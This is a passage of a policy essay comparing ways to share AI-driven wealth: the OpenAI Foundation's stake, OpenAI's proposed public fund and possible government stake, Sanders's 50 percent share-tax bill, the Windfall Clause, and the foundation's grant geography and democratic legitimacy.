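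In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth by investing in AI companies and the wider economy, The Decoder reported. OpenAI warned in the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), that gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". It called the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

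By July OpenAI was in early talks about giving the Trump administration a 5 percent stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* put the possible stake at 1 to 5 percent and reported that the discussions had gone on for more than a year. At the March valuation, 5 percent of OpenAI is worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 per American. A fund that held this stake and paid out 5 percent of its value each year would send each person about $6 a year.

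A bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in June would take ten times as large a share, through a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. His office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 each. If every company covered by the bill gave 5 percent of its stock instead of 50 percent, the dividend would be about $100 each.

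The tax would apply to companies with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026). Companies that later issued more shares, including to employees, would have to hand over half of the additional equity. That would stop them from diluting the public's stake, but it would also make raising money and paying staff in stock much more expensive.

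Sanders's office says the companies would bear any loss in their value and the government would not. This is true only in the sense that taxpayers would not have paid for the shares. If AI stocks halved, the fund would halve too, and a $1,000 dividend would become $500.

The bill would also shrink the Foundation's stake. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* describes the tax as payable in newly issued shares. OpenAI would have to double its share count for the public to own half the company, which would halve the Foundation's stake to about $95 billion. Americans would gain a claim on $426 billion of OpenAI stock, but the charity that is also supposed to serve people in other countries would lose half its wealth.

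*The Windfall Clause* (2019) would spread the gains across more of the world. It proposed that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. The money would benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm from the technology that produced it. If the clause took a fifth of annual profits above $1 trillion, OpenAI would owe nothing today, but a company with $2 trillion in annual profit would owe $200 billion a year, or about $24 for each person alive.

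OpenAI's old profit caps were a version of this idea, with profit above the caps going to the nonprofit. OpenAI removed them before the nonprofit received any excess profit, which is the best available evidence on how long such promises last. A company is most willing to make one while a windfall seems remote, and its investors have more reason to renegotiate as the windfall gets closer. A clause that outsiders could enforce in court would be worth much more than one the company could revise with its investors.

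| Arrangement | Who is entitled | Who decides | Countries reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nobody by right | 11 directors | Any, but mainly the US so far |
| Taxation | Whoever the law names | Elected legislators | Mainly the country that collects the tax |
| Alaska's dividend | Residents who meet the conditions | State legislature and governor | Part of one |
| Sanders's fund | Everyone in America | Congress sets the rules; seven commissioners manage the shares | One |
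| OpenAI's proposed fund | Every citizen | Not settled | One |
| Windfall Clause | Nobody by right | The company, then whoever distributes the donations | Any |

The arrangements in the table that give people the firmest claims also cover the fewest people, because a claim needs a government to enforce it and governments mostly answer to their own residents. OpenAI acknowledges in its April paper that "the solutions" must ultimately be global, but the fund it proposes would be for citizens.

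### Is a government stake better than a foundation's?

President Trump has also favored public ownership. He told reporters in June that AI companies could make Americans "a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). At the time, there was no legal mechanism for giving Americans a stake in these companies (Stan 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*).

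The Foundation, by contrast, already owns its shares. Its stake is about four and a half times the size of the largest donation OpenAI has discussed with the government. Congress didn't have to pass a law to create that stake, and no governor can veto the Foundation's grants. This is the best argument for foundation ownership, though it applies to only one company. A tax or public fund could also collect from OpenAI's competitors, which matters if one of them ends up earning most of the money.

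Critics of a government stake worry about its effect on the government. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that AI companies may want a public fund as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* calls the incentives perverse and considers 5 percent either a share of hype or far too little to cover the damage AI would do.

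The worry about incentives is reasonable, because if a safety rule lowered the value of AI companies by 10 percent, a $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion and every voter's dividend would fall. Sanders would have the fund's commissioners use their votes to block harmful decisions. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics of government stakes overlook their civic benefits. Either argument could be right about a well-run fund, but the president would nominate the commissioners, who might also use their votes for political purposes.

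The Foundation faces a similar temptation, since its grant budget depends on OpenAI's share price. Because it has fewer people to please, it could more easily accept a loss for the sake of safety, but it could also more easily compromise on safety to avoid a loss without anybody noticing.

### Who should choose the purposes

The political philosopher Rob Reich, in *Just Giving* (2018), argues that large foundations fit badly in a democracy. A foundation's directors can ignore the public without losing sales, as a business would, or an election, as a politician might. They can also commit money for generations to purposes they choose, and other taxpayers help pay for those choices through the foundation's tax breaks.

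The OpenAI Foundation's 11 directors don't answer to voters, and most also have duties to the company. The Foundation's tax break could be large. If taxable investors sold a $190 billion stake that had cost them almost nothing, a 20 percent tax on the gain would raise about $38 billion. The Foundation would ordinarily pay no tax on the same sale.

The tax argument is weaker than it looks, because the investors would keep the other $152 billion for themselves, while the Foundation has to use everything for charitable purposes. On money alone, the public does worse with the Foundation only if its $190 billion does less good than $38 billion of government spending, which means less than a fifth as much good per dollar. That could happen if the Foundation waited decades to spend the money or chose its grants very badly.

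Reich offers two defenses of foundations, and the OpenAI Foundation fits one better than the other. The first is pluralism, the idea that a society benefits when many groups pursue different views of the public good instead of leaving everything to the majority. The OpenAI Foundation, which has more assets than Gates or Lilly, serves that purpose less well than many small foundations would, because the same few people choose where all its money goes. Dividing some of the money among independent charities would make it more pluralistic.

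The second is discovery. Foundations can pay for risky, long-term experiments that companies avoid because they can't profit from them and politicians avoid because the results come after the next election. The planned trials of off-patent Alzheimer's treatments are a strong example. Helping American cities adopt AI is a weaker one, since city governments have the money and a reason to try it themselves.

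Emma Saunders-Hastings argues in *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022) that philanthropy can put donors in an objectionable position of power over other people even when those people benefit. A renter who gets help from an AI tool the Foundation funded is better off, but had no say in whether the money should have gone to lawyers instead. Unrestricted grants reduce this problem because they let local groups decide how to spend the money, but the Foundation still decides which groups get them.

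A defender of the Foundation can reply that elections leave out most of the people OpenAI's mission is meant to benefit. If the Foundation gave its shares to the US government, voters in a country with about 4 percent of the world's population would decide how to use them, and those voters have little reason to spend the money abroad. A farmer in Malawi can vote for neither the Foundation's board nor Congress. This reply is persuasive only to the extent that the Foundation spends its money to benefit people in other countries.

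The democratic objection is therefore a stronger reason to change how the Foundation chooses its purposes than to take away its shares. Siddarth and Zaremba want citizens to have "real voice in the institutions shaping economic change", and the Foundation is one of those institutions. It could let a randomly selected panel of people from many countries decide how to spend $100 million a year, about a tenth of its current grants. Consulting community groups, as OpenAI's Nonprofit Commission did in 2025, gives people less power because the directors can ignore the advice.

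### Where the recipients are

A spokesperson for the Foundation said in December that its shares would support the mission of ensuring that AI benefits all of humanity, TMTPost reported. Most of the recipients the Foundation has named so far are American. Both rounds of the People-First AI Fund went to US organizations, and the larger medical grants with known recipients went mostly to US universities and research institutes.

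If the Foundation divided $1 billion equally among the world's people, about $41 million would go to people in the United States. The 2026 round of the community fund alone spent $50 million, all of it in the United States, which is about 15 cents per American.

This comparison exaggerates the imbalance, because the people who benefit from a grant often don't live where its recipient is based. A hospital in Nairobi can use open drug data from North Carolina, although legal help in Bakersfield, California, serves only people there. A fair count would record where each grant is spent, where the expected beneficiaries live, and whether people in poorer countries could afford the result.

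The Foundation also has ordinary reasons to start with American charities. Its staff is small, checking a foreign charity takes more work, and the officials and campaigners who pressed it to help communities were American. These reasons are a good explanation for where the first year or two of grants go, but not for where the whole $25 billion goes.

Some of the Foundation's newer programs could reach further. Its work on AI forecasting is meant for small farmers, and Siddarth and Zaremba plan to support public services "around the world", especially for the people existing systems serve worst. They have not said how much of the $250 million for economic work will be spent outside the United States. That share will be easy to calculate once the Foundation names the recipients.
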